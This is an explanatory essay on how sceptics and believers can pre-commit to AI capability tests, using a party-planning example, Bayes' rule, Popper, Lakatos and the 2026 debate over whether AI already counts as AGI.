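# Tests that would convince sceptics of what AI can do, and how to commit to them in advance

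## What it means to set a test for AI in advance

A pre-committed criterion for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a test, a pass mark and a stated change of view or action, all written down before anyone knows the result. It is meant to settle disputes over capability claims, which are claims that an AI system can do a specified task to a specified standard under specified conditions. Without one, these disputes tend to follow a pattern in which a system does what doubters had called impossible, the doubters name a harder task, and believers accuse them of goalpost moving. Goalpost moving means replacing a test after a system has passed it, without having said beforehand what would justify the change.

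Suppose a woman says that no AI can plan a child's birthday party from start to finish, and a friend asks what would prove her wrong. "An AI that plans a party" is too vague an answer, because it could count a chatbot that only drafts a list of games, or a program that orders the cake while a parent quietly corrects the address. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who made this task one of her predictions for 2026, defined it more precisely in *hurtling through 2026* (2026): find a date, write the invitation, track the replies, and order suitable food and a cake for about twenty guests within a budget. With the task defined, the doubter still has five things to write down, and the figures here are only for illustration.

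| Part | What the doubter might write |
|---|---|
| Task | Plan a party for about twenty children, from choosing the date to ordering the cake |
| Conditions | One paragraph of instructions, an email account, a browser and a payment card; no human help after the start |
| Pass mark | At least 18 parties out of 20 go ahead with food for every guest and no mistake that a parent had to repair |
| Deadline | 31 December 2027 |
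| Judge | A named party organiser with no stake in the answer |
| Change of view | The doubter says publicly that she was wrong and stops using the claim in arguments about AI |

If any row is left blank, one side can dispute or ignore the result. With no deadline, the believer can always answer "not yet". With no judge, the two friends end up arguing over whether a late cake counts. Without the last row, the doubter can admit that the machine passed and carry on as before. The test is worth setting only if the question is a crux, meaning that its answer would change at least one side's view.

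The case for writing all this down first is older than AI. The philosopher Karl Popper (1957) argued in *Science*, a lecture on how science differs from its imitations, that a confirmation should count only when it comes from a risky prediction, one that could have failed. He said people can avoid this risk by predicting so vaguely that nothing could count as a failure, which he called a soothsayer's trick, or by reinterpreting the theory after an unwelcome result. "No AI really understands a party" is vague in this way, and "that party was too easy", said afterwards, is a reinterpretation. Popper granted that such a rescue is always possible, but he objected that a theory its supporters can always rescue no longer rules anything out.

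### The terms of a test

Twenty real parties cost money, and a failed one disappoints children, so researchers usually use a proxy, a cheaper test that stands in for the task they care about. A common proxy in AI research is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. WebArena, for example, is a benchmark of chores on websites. A system that does well on it can probably fill in a bakery's order form, but its score doesn't show whether it would notice that the bakery never confirmed the order.

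A test score depends on more than the model. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) write the tested unit as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment it acts in and U the user or institution that assigns the task. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and prompts and limits its number of attempts. Zhu and Cai cite SWE-agent, a coding system whose designers gave the model special commands for searching and editing files, as evidence that changing the interface can change the same model's performance. In the party test, a model without access to a calendar would fail at the first step because of the harness.

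Elicitation is the effort that testers make to get a system's best performance. If a system fails after an afternoon of careless prompting, that is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. But someone can always blame a failure on poor prompting and propose one more prompt. A good criterion therefore specifies who sets up the system and how much time and money they may spend.

Interpreting a score also requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of specified people on the same task under the same conditions. In the original WebArena study, as Zhu and Cai report, the best agent completed 14.41% of tasks and people completed 78.24%. On OSWorld, a similar benchmark for desktop computers, people completed 72.4% and the best agent less than 12.2%. Later systems did much better. People failed more than a fifth of the tasks on both benchmarks, so a sceptic who demanded a perfect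 score would have asked for more than people achieved. The baseline also depends on which people are chosen. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* (Kahn, 2026) describes two recent proposals for measuring artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as a person across the board. Researchers at Google DeepMind would compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education, while a team led by Dan Hendrycks at the Center for AI Safety chose "a well-educated adult". For the party, the choice might be between a parent and a professional organiser.

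A high score can also mislead if the model's training data contained the test's questions or answers, because the model may repeat an answer without having worked it out. This problem is called contamination. Cotra took a related precaution when she predicted how well AI would play the strategy card game *Slay the Spire 2*. She excluded systems whose developers had trained them on guides to the game, and she chose the sequel over the original because there was probably more about the original to memorise.

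The last step is resolution, in which a named source or judge decides whether a system has met the criterion. This can be difficult even for careful forecasters. Cotra had predicted that AI would probably not, by the end of 2026, write a paper from scratch that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference could publish. By August, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but several people told her that the agents could not explain the work well enough to write the paper. She called the result ambiguous, but said the prediction felt "beaten in spirit" because she had mostly been thinking of the mathematics. Her reading is candid and may well be right, but she settled on it after the event, and a sceptic who had bet on the wording could fairly object.

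### Once, reliably, or worth using

Suppose an AI system plans a party and a recording of it circulates. One viewer takes this as proof that AI can plan a party, but a sceptic is unconvinced. Both may be right, because "AI can plan a party" could mean that a system has done it once, that it does it reliably, or that it is worth using for the purpose.

Zhu and Cai write that one completed run can be valuable evidence that a task is feasible while showing little about how often the system would succeed. It shows even less if nobody knows how many attempts came before it. A system that succeeds one time in ten has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent tries.

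It takes many trials to establish how reliable a system is. If a system succeeds with probability *p* on each party, and the parties are independent and equally hard, the probability that it succeeds at *n* in a row is *pⁿ*. Setting *pⁿ* to 0.05 gives the lowest success rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% standard, after *n* successes in a row. One success in one attempt rules out only rates below 5%. Ten in ten rules out rates below about 74%, and thirty in thirty rules out rates below about 90%. Even a system that succeeds nine times in ten will get through eight parties in a row only about 43% of the time. Zhu and Cai report this pattern from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, where systems that sometimes finished a task did much worse when the testers required success on every repeat. They make a similar point about a well-known measure of progress, which is the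 length of task (in human working time) that a system completes half the time, although many uses demand a higher success rate.

Whether an AI is worth using depends on the alternatives and on how much money and effort it takes, including set-up, computing and the time a person spends checking its work. Cotra marked her own party forecast "unclear" in August 2026 partly because agents might be able to plan a child's party only with more trouble and expense than anyone would accept. If so, the absence of AI-planned parties is poor evidence that AI cannot plan them. Wide use does not prove reliability either, since users may be catching the mistakes themselves.

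Our doubter probably meant "reliably", and her friend has shown her "once". A criterion that names the claim would have spared them the argument.

### The AI effect

Some doubters accept that a machine has done a task well, but then stop counting that task as a sign of intelligence. This tendency is called the AI effect. Several people noticed it early, and later writers have mixed up their words. Garson O'Toole's chronology of these sayings, *Quote* (2024), starts with a 1971 remark that AI is a collective name for problems nobody yet knows how to solve properly by computer. For 1979 he quotes the AI historian Pamela McCorduck, who wrote that each time somebody got a computer to do something new "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". In the 2004 edition of *Machines Who Think*, she described an "odd paradox" in which practical successes were absorbed into the fields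 that found them useful, leaving AI researchers with the failures.

The best-known version is "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", which Douglas Hofstadter credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler. In *CV*, a page of his own adages, Tesler writes that he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", in about 1970. The popular version is about the label of a research field, whereas Tesler was talking about people who define humanity by its intelligence and therefore conclude that whatever a machine (or an animal) can do must be something other than intelligence.

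In *John McCarthy*, a 2011 obituary, Bertrand Meyer recalled hearing McCarthy, who gave the field of AI its name, complain, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more". O'Toole found no earlier source for the line. Meyer's own example is automatic garbage collection, which recycles computer memory that a program no longer needs. It was once advanced AI and is now a routine part of a smartphone.

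Alan Turing had already suggested another reason people stop crediting a machine with intelligence, which is that they learn how it works. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) quotes his remark that one man might consider an object intelligent and another not, because the second "would have found out the rules of its behaviour".

Some doubters who change a test after a machine passes it are surely prejudiced, but Bailey offers a fairer reading in *Reframing the "AI Effect"*. People once thought that only a machine with general intelligence could beat the best humans at chess, because humans draw on so many abilities when they play. Then, in 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, though it could do nothing else. The doubters had learned that chess was a bad proxy for general intelligence. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) describes a similar change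 outside AI, where intelligence tests came to value numerical calculation less, partly because calculating machines had spread. An observer cannot easily tell this kind of learning from an excuse unless the doubter said in advance what would count as a reason to change the test.

McCarthy, who was not an AI sceptic, also played down a machine's success. Weeks after Deep Blue's victory, McCarthy (1997) argued in *AI as Sport* that the match had taught the field little. Chess was known as the fruit fly of AI, a simple organism for studying general mechanisms, but he thought programmers had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race. Their programs needed many millions of times as much computing as a human player does. The programs had dropped two humanlike methods found in early programs, which were to consider only the promising moves and to reject a move because a similar one had already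 turned out badly. They also treated the position as a whole, whereas people often divide the board into regions. He proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, perhaps one second per move on a standard machine.

There is good evidence that John McCarthy did not invent his complaint about brute force to explain away Deep Blue's win in 1997. Sixteen years earlier, *John McCarthy and computer chess* (mclure, 1981), a message to an online chess group written after a dinner with him, reported that he had lost patience with programs that relied more and more on brute force. The evidence would be stronger if he had also set a pass mark in 1981, with a cap on computation. Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, disagreed with him about the outcome. In *Deep Blue and human intelligence*, a collection of reactions from 1997, Simon admits that he had not expected brute force to be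 the way to beat people, but says that this did not diminish the accomplishment.

### Lowering the bar

Believers have their own version of the fault. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which an article in Communications of the ACM cites as an example of early overpromising. His prediction at least had a deadline, so anyone could see in 1985 that it had failed, which is harder to see with a vaguer promise.

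In March 2026, Kahn reports, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, how soon AI might start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion, which Fridman offered as a definition of AGI. "I think it's now", Huang replied, noting that Fridman had said a billion but "didn't say forever". Later in the conversation, he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. Fridman's test didn't specify how long the company must keep its value or how much help people may give, so Huang could count a company that was worth $1 billion only briefly.

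A precise test can also measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Kahn cites reporting by The Information that the company's 2023 contract with Microsoft defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. An accountant could come close to determining whether a technology meets that definition. But profits depend on prices, rivals and demand, and a very profitable product may do only a narrow range of tasks.

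People also tend to see intelligence in programs that have little. This is called the ELIZA effect, after a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist mostly with stock questions. In 2014 another chatbot, Eugene Goostman, passed a live competition based on Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for human in a typed conversation, even though it had almost none of the other abilities that people have.

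### Who needs a criterion

Forecasters need a test set in advance so that they can be shown to be wrong and learn from it. When the AI company Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to restate the prediction more precisely before giving it a probability of around 6%. Without agreed wording, two forecasters may seem to disagree when they don't. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complains that people talk past each other in abstractions such as "fast versus slow takeoff", and suggests that each side describe concretely what it expects to happen.

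A public body needs a criterion because it has to act. Zhu and Cai recommend letting an AI system do more only where there is evidence that its authority can be limited and that its failures can be detected and safely recovered from. The principle is sensible, but an agency that adopts it without pass marks will have to choose them later, under pressure from a supplier that wants a sale or a public reacting to a recent accident.

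Confusing the three claims is an expensive mistake for employers. A firm that buys a system because of one demonstration pays for its failures later, and a firm that rejected a system after a poor trial two years ago may be relying on a result that no longer holds. Setting a written pass mark and a date for repeating the trial guards against both errors.

When IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the philosopher John Searle objected that Watson did not know it had won. That objection applies whatever the score, so a sceptic who holds it can say so before the match and decline the test. A sceptic who thinks the score matters should say beforehand what score would convince her. Either one risks her credibility if she waits until the machine has won, because even a sound objection will then look like an excuse.

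## How much a test result should change a belief, and when a passed test may be replaced

A doubter who has written down her test still has to decide how much the result should change her belief. The result rarely settles a capability claim, because a system without the ability may pass by luck or by a shortcut, and a capable system may fail because of a poor harness. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives how much the belief should change.

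### Bayes' rule

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. In this form the rule is:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose our doubter gives a 10% chance to the claim that a certain system can plan parties reliably. She thinks a capable system would pass her test 90% of the time. She thinks an incapable one would still pass 30% of the time, because bakers phone back about muddled orders and kind parents overlook mistakes. A pass is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3), so it raises her odds from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. A capable system fails 10% of the time and an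 incapable one 70%, so a failure divides her odds by seven, to 1:63, or about 1.6%.

If she tightens the test until an incapable system would pass only 3% of the time, the likelihood ratio of a pass becomes 30, her odds become 30 to 9, and her belief rises to about 77%. The system and its score are the same as before. The only difference is that a system that cannot plan a party is now less likely to get that score.

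The table shows the same calculation for three starting beliefs. An incapable system passes the loose test 30% of the time and the strict test 3% of the time.

| Belief before | Passes loose test | Fails loose test | Passes strict test | Fails strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 0.14% | 23% | 0.10% |
| 10% | 25% | 1.6% | 77% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 75% | 12.5% | 97% | 9.3% |

Someone who started at 1% should be at about 3% after a pass on the loose test. She will look stubborn to a friend who went from 50% to 75%, although both have multiplied their odds by three. Arguing about the 30% figure before the test would be more useful than arguing about each other's open-mindedness.

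Repeating the loose test may add little evidence. Three passes would multiply the odds by 27 if an incapable system would pass only by luck each time. But if it passes because the bakers always phone back, it will pass again for the same reason.

### A failure counts only if a pass would have counted

Before the test, the doubter can work out how likely each result is. A pass has a probability of 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.3, which is 36%. So she has a 36% chance of moving up to 25% and a 64% chance of moving down to 1.6%. The average of those two beliefs, weighted by their chances, is 9% + 1%, exactly the 10% she started with. This holds for any test and any numbers:

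P(claim) = P(pass) × P(claim given a pass) + P(fail) × P(claim given a failure)

This is usually called conservation of expected evidence. So if a pass would leave her at 10%, a failure must too. A sceptic who says before a mathematics olympiad that a gold medal would only be pattern matching cannot cite a poor score afterwards as support. He can reject the test, as Searle in effect did with Watson, but then he has to ignore the result whether it is a pass or a failure. Likewise, a believer who would blame every failure on bad prompting gets no support from a pass.

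A pass and a failure can change a belief by different amounts. Suppose a capable system passes a very hard test 20% of the time and an incapable one 1%. A pass raises a 10% belief that the system is capable to about 69%, while a failure lowers it only to about 8%. Sceptics can reasonably demand strong evidence by setting very hard tests, but they should not read much into failures.

Applied to an AI test, Popper's demand for risky predictions means that an incapable system should seldom pass, which fits this arithmetic. Popper did not accept the rest of the Bayesian account, since he denied that surviving a test makes a theory more probable. The philosopher Deborah Mayo has a closely related idea, the severe test. She argues that a result is good evidence for a claim only if it fits the claim and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit had the claim been false. An incapable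 system would fail the doubter's loose test 70% of the time and the doubter's strict test 97% of the time.

Mayo's approach does not require starting beliefs. This suits a public dispute, because the two sides will never agree on them but can at least investigate how often an incapable system passes the test. Its drawback is that someone who has to place a bet or buy a system needs a probability, and severity alone does not supply one.

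### How often an incapable system would pass

The 30% in the example was a guess. Testers can sometimes do better by changing the test so that only a system with the ability should still succeed.

The classic case is Clever Hans, a horse who became famous in Germany in 1904 for answering sums by tapping his hoof. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, retells his story for AI researchers in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Observers suspected the trainer of signalling the answers, but Hans succeeded with the trainer away, and a study that year judged his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans had been reading people's expressions to learn when to stop tapping.

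A horse that could not count was passing the ordinary sums about as often as a horse that could count would have. The likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1, and a thousand more such sums would not have shown whether the horse could count. Pfungst's questions were informative because a horse that only read faces could not answer them.

Mitchell did something similar with GPT-3, an early large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word). A 2023 paper had found that GPT-3 matched or beat people on most of a set of analogy tests, such as working out how *pqrs* should change if *abc* changes to *abd*. Mitchell and Martha Lewis rewrote the letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, while the GPT models did much worse. Those models are now old, so the finding is weak evidence about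 current ones, but the method of keeping the tested ability the same while changing everything else still works.

Testers can also ask how a system reached its answer. Mitchell's group gave three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from coloured grids and applies it to a new one. When the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The other 30% suggests that the rate at which an incapable system passes is well above zero, but it doesn't measure that rate, because it is a share of correct answers.

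Passing an exam designed for people may be much weaker evidence of a language model's abilities than of a person's. In *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review, Mitchell points out that bar examiners assume the candidate has not memorised a large part of the internet. They also rely on the fact that a person who has one skill usually has similar ones. Mitchell argues that neither assumption is safe for a language model, which can do very well on one problem and badly on a similar one.

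Failures can also mislead. Jean Piaget concluded that babies under about nine months do not know that a hidden object still exists, because they do not search for a toy under a cloth. Many later psychologists think the babies do know, but forget the toy or cannot coordinate the movements needed to get it. Similarly, when Mitchell's group showed the grid puzzles to models as images, the models sometimes stated the right rule but got the dimensions of the grid wrong. For the party test, suppose a careless set-up cuts a capable system's pass rate from 90% to 40%. A failure on the loose test then lowers the doubter's belief from 10% to only about 8.7%, whereas a failure in a properly prepared trial would have lowered it to 1.6%. She therefore needs to settle the elicitation in advance.

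### What happens when developers train for the test

A test's likelihood ratio falls once the test becomes well known, because developers work towards it and systems without the general ability begin to pass. If the pass rate of incapable systems climbs from 3% to 30% and then to 80%, a pass that once raised a 10% belief to 77% will raise it only to 25% and then to 11%. Scores rise throughout, so the evidence seems to the public to be growing while each pass becomes weaker evidence. Leaked test questions have the same effect. Hackett, in *The biggest mistake in AI research*, traces the problem to the field's work on chess and connects it with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it.

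In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who says that companies spend billions of dollars on having doctors and other experts write questions and worked answers aimed at the skills that benchmarks measure. Millidge compares this to the expert systems of earlier decades, whose builders paid specialists to turn their knowledge into rules. He took it as a reason to expect human-level AI somewhat later.

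Failing a test can become stronger evidence when systems have prepared heavily for it. Suppose that, after training, capable systems pass 99% of the time and incapable ones 80%. A failure then lowers a 10% belief that a system is capable to about 0.6%, while a pass raises it only to about 12%. An old and much-practised test can therefore still be worth running to rule systems out.

A trained skill can still be a real ability, though, since training is also how a system acquires abilities. Patel describes a dinner where a biologist said AI would struggle to tell whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looks like one, which was part of her work. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and they could easily train for it. Both had a point, depending on the claim being tested. A system that trains on some of a laboratory's slides and succeeds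 on fresh ones has fairly passed a test of whether AI can recognise macrophages on that laboratory's slides. But the same success is almost no evidence that AI can pick up new work as a junior colleague does, because a system that needed special training for every task would have succeeded too.

Patel calls this a crux of his disagreement with people who expect AI to transform the economy within a few years. He thinks workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each small part of their jobs. His opponents can answer that it is cheaper to teach a model a skill once than to have it learn the skill again at every firm. Patel accepts this for common tools such as web browsers, but says too much of most jobs is specific to one company. A test of his view should use tasks that the developers did not know about when they trained the system.

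### The argument in *Nature*

Most disputes about moving the goalposts are about how easily an incapable system could have passed the test, though few of the people involved put it that way. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. The four are academics in philosophy, linguistics and computer science at the University of California San Diego. As Johnson reports for the university, they argue that language models are already artificial general intelligence by reasonable standards, and that critics ask of machines what they would not ask of a person.

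They define general intelligence by breadth (ability in many fields) and depth (strong performance in each). They argue that a machine need not be perfect or master every subject, because no human meets either standard. They add that it need not work like a human brain or surpass human beings. They answer the complaint that models state falsehoods with confidence by noting that people have false memories. To the objection that a model has no body, they reply that Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

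Chen and colleagues do not rely on one decisive test. They arrange the evidence in three tiers, as Johnson describes them:

- basic literacy and adequate conversation, as in Turing's imitation game
- expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields
- revolutionary scientific breakthroughs

They say that the best models have met the standards for conversation and expert performance. In a 2025 experiment at the same university, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real people. Requiring a revolutionary breakthrough is a very hard test of the kind described above. Few people ever make one, so a system's failure to do so is only weak evidence that it lacks general intelligence.

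Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* also complains that standards rise whenever a machine meets them. It reports a friend's suggestion that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike, and notes that GPT-4.5's success at the imitation game barely made the news. This is good evidence that public attitudes have changed, but weaker evidence that any particular sceptic has moved the goalposts, because the people who once cared about the imitation game may not be the ones now asking for something else. Showing that a sceptic has moved the goalposts requires a record of what that same person earlier promised to accept.

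The reply came from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims made for language models. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their response to *Nature*, they make two separate complaints. The first is that the tests were only proxies, which systems can pass without general intelligence. The second is that people have weakened the meaning of AGI until existing systems fit it.

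Their case about proxies is strong for particular tests. They recall that Eugene Goostman got through the imitation game by using conversational tricks and exploiting inexpert judges. They also cite medical studies in which models stayed accurate even when key information was missing, yet became unstable after small changes to the questions. Getting the answer without the information needed to work it out resembles what Clever Hans did. In another study they describe, language models often gave news sources the same final ratings as people did, but the models stayed confident when the evidence was thin, whereas people held back.

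Quattrociocchi and colleagues then go too far in writing that similarity of behaviour alone gives no insight into whether the processes behind it support judgement or reliable generalisation. They cite an experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs of people, even new ones, and nobody concluded that pigeons reason flexibly. But the instability in the medical studies and the misplaced confidence about news sources are also behaviour. If those failures count against general intelligence, then a model that stayed steady under small changes and held back when the evidence was weak must also get some credit. The argument is a good reason to design better tests of behaviour, but not to disregard behaviour.

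Their economic evidence is also less direct than it looks. They cite an estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by at most 0.66% over ten years, and 2023 studies of how much of an occupation's work AI could do. The estimate is a forecast, the studies describe much older systems, and productivity depends on how firms use a technology as well as what it can do.

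### Whether the term was redefined downwards

Marcus says he has kept the same standard for AGI while other people have changed theirs. In May 2023 he defined AGI as flexible, general intelligence with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's. He reports in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief* that Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, two of the people who coined the term, approved this definition at the time. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis also offered example tasks, such as following a film's plot and its characters' motives, or working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. He later co-authored *A Definition of AGI* with Hendrycks, Song and many others, which proposes comparing AI systems with a well-educated adult.

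This record is a better defence than most sceptics can offer, because anyone can check it against what he says today. It would be stronger if it included numbers. "Reliability comparable to human intelligence" does not specify which people or what error rate, and two honest judges could disagree about whether a system counts as a competent cook.

Marcus accuses the other side of redefining AGI in several ways. One is to define it by economic output instead of mental ability, for instance by asking whether AI can do 80% of economically valuable work. He objects that a company could in principle automate every job with a separate specialised program, which would be impressive but not general. He adds that if $100 billion in profits were enough, the iPhone achieved AGI long ago. In January 2025 Mitchell told Science Friday's *‘Artificial General Intelligence’ Is Apparently Coming. What Is It?*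 that the term had gained such prestige that people would try "to redefine it into existence".

She also argued that fluent conversation, like chess, is a bad proxy for general intelligence, although people had assumed that both would require it. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Mitchell said that researchers adopted the term AGI because projects such as the chess computer Deep Blue seemed to be narrowing their field.

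But some of the people Marcus accuses of lowering the bar were measuring something else. In Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models already had the key property of generality, much as the ENIAC of 1945 was a general-purpose computer despite its faults. The journalist Musser wrote *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* after OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that its new model, Astra, meant AGI had arrived or was close. Musser treats generality and level of ability separately, so that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas told him that AGI arrived with language, because people could then ask a model to do an open-ended range of things. In the same article Joscha Bach, also an early advocate of AGI, says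 that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet. No test result could settle their disagreement, because Agüera y Arcas is asking how many kinds of thing a system can do and Bach is asking how efficiently it learns.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to the *Nature* comment, criticises Chen and colleagues for a related slip: they begin with general intelligence and end up talking about AGI. Toner, a writer on AI policy, explains that such slips matter more than they used to because AI has progressed so unevenly that systems may meet the various definitions at very different times. If AI had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, systems would have met them all at about the same time.

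In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He checked it against different families of AGI definition, and only those based on task performance supported it. Definitions based on a full profile of mental abilities, or on how efficiently a system learns new skills, did not. The claim could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing labour. He did all the scoring himself, so another scorer might disagree on the details, but would probably still find that the verdict varies with the definition.

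### Patel's defence of moving the goalposts

Patel admits that he has changed his tests. He writes that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. Researchers have since overcome what he thought were the main obstacles, including general understanding and reasoning, but that automation has not happened. He concludes that there is more to intelligence and work than he had realised, and that his old definition of AGI was too narrow.

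Patel's thought experiment is the same as the visit to 1995, but he draws the opposite conclusion. In the 1995 version, someone imagines showing today's AI to a person in the past and infers that we already have humanlike intelligence. Patel infers that people in the past, himself included, were wrong about what the tests would show. His version has the advantage of comparing the tests with something outside them. He defines AGI as the ability to automate completely 95% of knowledge-work jobs, and he has kept that definition while the tests changed. He can count jobs, see that systems pass the tests without being able to do those jobs, and raise his estimate of how often an incapable system would pass.

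Patel's evidence about the target has weaknesses. He reasons that companies would pay trillions of dollars a year for models as able as people, and he put AI developers' revenue four orders of magnitude short of that. The gap is closing fast. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, which is hundreds of times less than the world's knowledge-work wages. Revenue is also only a proxy for ability, since slow adoption could hold it down. Patel rejects that explanation because firms hire skilled newcomers all the time and put them to work at once. This is a fair argument against the idea that adoption must take decades, but a firm doesn't need to rewrite its rules on data and liability for a new employee, as it might for an AI model.

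More awkwardly, he expects to do it again. He predicts that by 2030 AI companies will have made significant progress on continual learning (the ability to keep learning on the job), and that he will be saying AGI still needs "X, Y, and Z". If he already believes that continual learning will not be enough, conservation of expected evidence requires him to discount it now, and to his credit he does. But until he says what X, Y and Z are, nobody can tell whether adding them later reflects a discovery about the nature of work or is an excuse.

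### A rule for fair revision

A pass can give a doubter good reason to think less of her test. Suppose she does not know whether her party test is loose or strict, as the table defines them, and gives each a 50% chance. An incapable system would then pass 16.5% of the time on average, and a pass raises her belief that the system is capable from 10% to about 38%. It also raises her belief that the test was loose from 50% to about 75%, because passes are more common on loose tests. If she says "that was easier than I thought", she is probably right, but her belief in the system should still rise above 10%.

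She can then look for evidence about the test itself, as Pfungst did. Her belief should settle at 25% if she finds that the test was loose, and at 77% if it was strict. To return to 10%, she would have to claim that an incapable system passes as often as a capable one, which would mean that the earlier failures she pointed out were not evidence either.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos judged a research programme by its whole series of revisions, calling it progressive if they led to new predictions and degenerating if they only accommodated unfavourable results. In *Summits and Goalposts*, gus1365199 applies this to AI with two examples from astronomy. Defenders of an Earth-centred universe added epicycles, extra circles in the planets' paths, to account for observations already made. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, Newton's followers proposed an unseen planet and calculated its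 position, and Johann Galle looked there and found Neptune. They had risked being wrong, as astronomers later were when they explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit with another unseen planet, Vulcan, which nobody ever found.

gus1365199 argues that, by this standard, the ARC-AGI series is a fair way to keep making the tests harder. François Chollet published a theory of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, with a set of grid puzzles to test it. As systems caught up, he and his colleagues released new versions that targeted named abilities. The March 2026 version, for example, targeted exploration and planning. Leading models scored under 1% on that version when gus1365199 wrote. By September the ARC Prize Foundation had measured 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with its standard harness, so machines could pass the new test.

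Under Lakatos's distinction, a critic could still publish a precise new test after every pass and never admit that the passes had changed her mind. Combining his idea with Bayes' rule gives a fuller standard. A person who replaces a passed test acts fairly if she says what the pass showed, explains why the test was a faulty proxy, changes her belief by the amount the pass still warrants, and commits to the next test before seeing any results.

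In the party example, the system has passed with 18 good parties out of 20, and the doubter wants a new test. She first grants that it can find a date, track replies and keep to a budget. She then says that the bakers phoned back about every unclear order, so the test did not show whether the system notices its own mistakes. Anyone can check this fault by reading the call records or by running the test again with bakers who do not phone. By contrast, nothing could confirm or refute the objection that the system "doesn't really understand parties".

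Next she moves from 10% to 25% and says so publicly. Then she writes down the new test, with silent bakers and a pass mark, before anyone has tried the system on it. If she tried twenty variations privately and published the one that the system failed, we would learn only that she had looked for a failure. Similarly, when benchmark designers keep only the problems that current systems get wrong, those systems score near zero on the day of release because of how the designers chose the problems. Only the scores of later systems count as evidence.

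Believers who want to replace a failed test, or a demanding definition, have the same four duties. A company that adopts an easier definition of AGI should say which older standard its system did not meet and what was wrong with that standard. Patel fulfils most of these duties. He concedes the progress, keeps his target and explains why the old proxies failed, but he has not yet fixed his next test. Marcus fixed his definition early but left the pass marks vague. Chen and colleagues set out their tiers openly, but only after models had met two of them, so their scheme is best judged by what they say when the next system succeeds or falls short.

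Who makes the revision also matters. Aguilera Briones argues that a definition from a company that profits from the verdict is less fit to serve as a public standard, though not necessarily false, just as a safety rule would be less fit if the regulated firm had written it. Microsoft and OpenAI partly recognised this in October 2025, when they agreed that an independent panel of experts must verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. Scientific American asked how the panel would decide. Unless the panel writes down its standard before OpenAI makes the declaration, it will be choosing a test for a system it can already examine.

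## Matches between programs and champions in chess, shogi and Go

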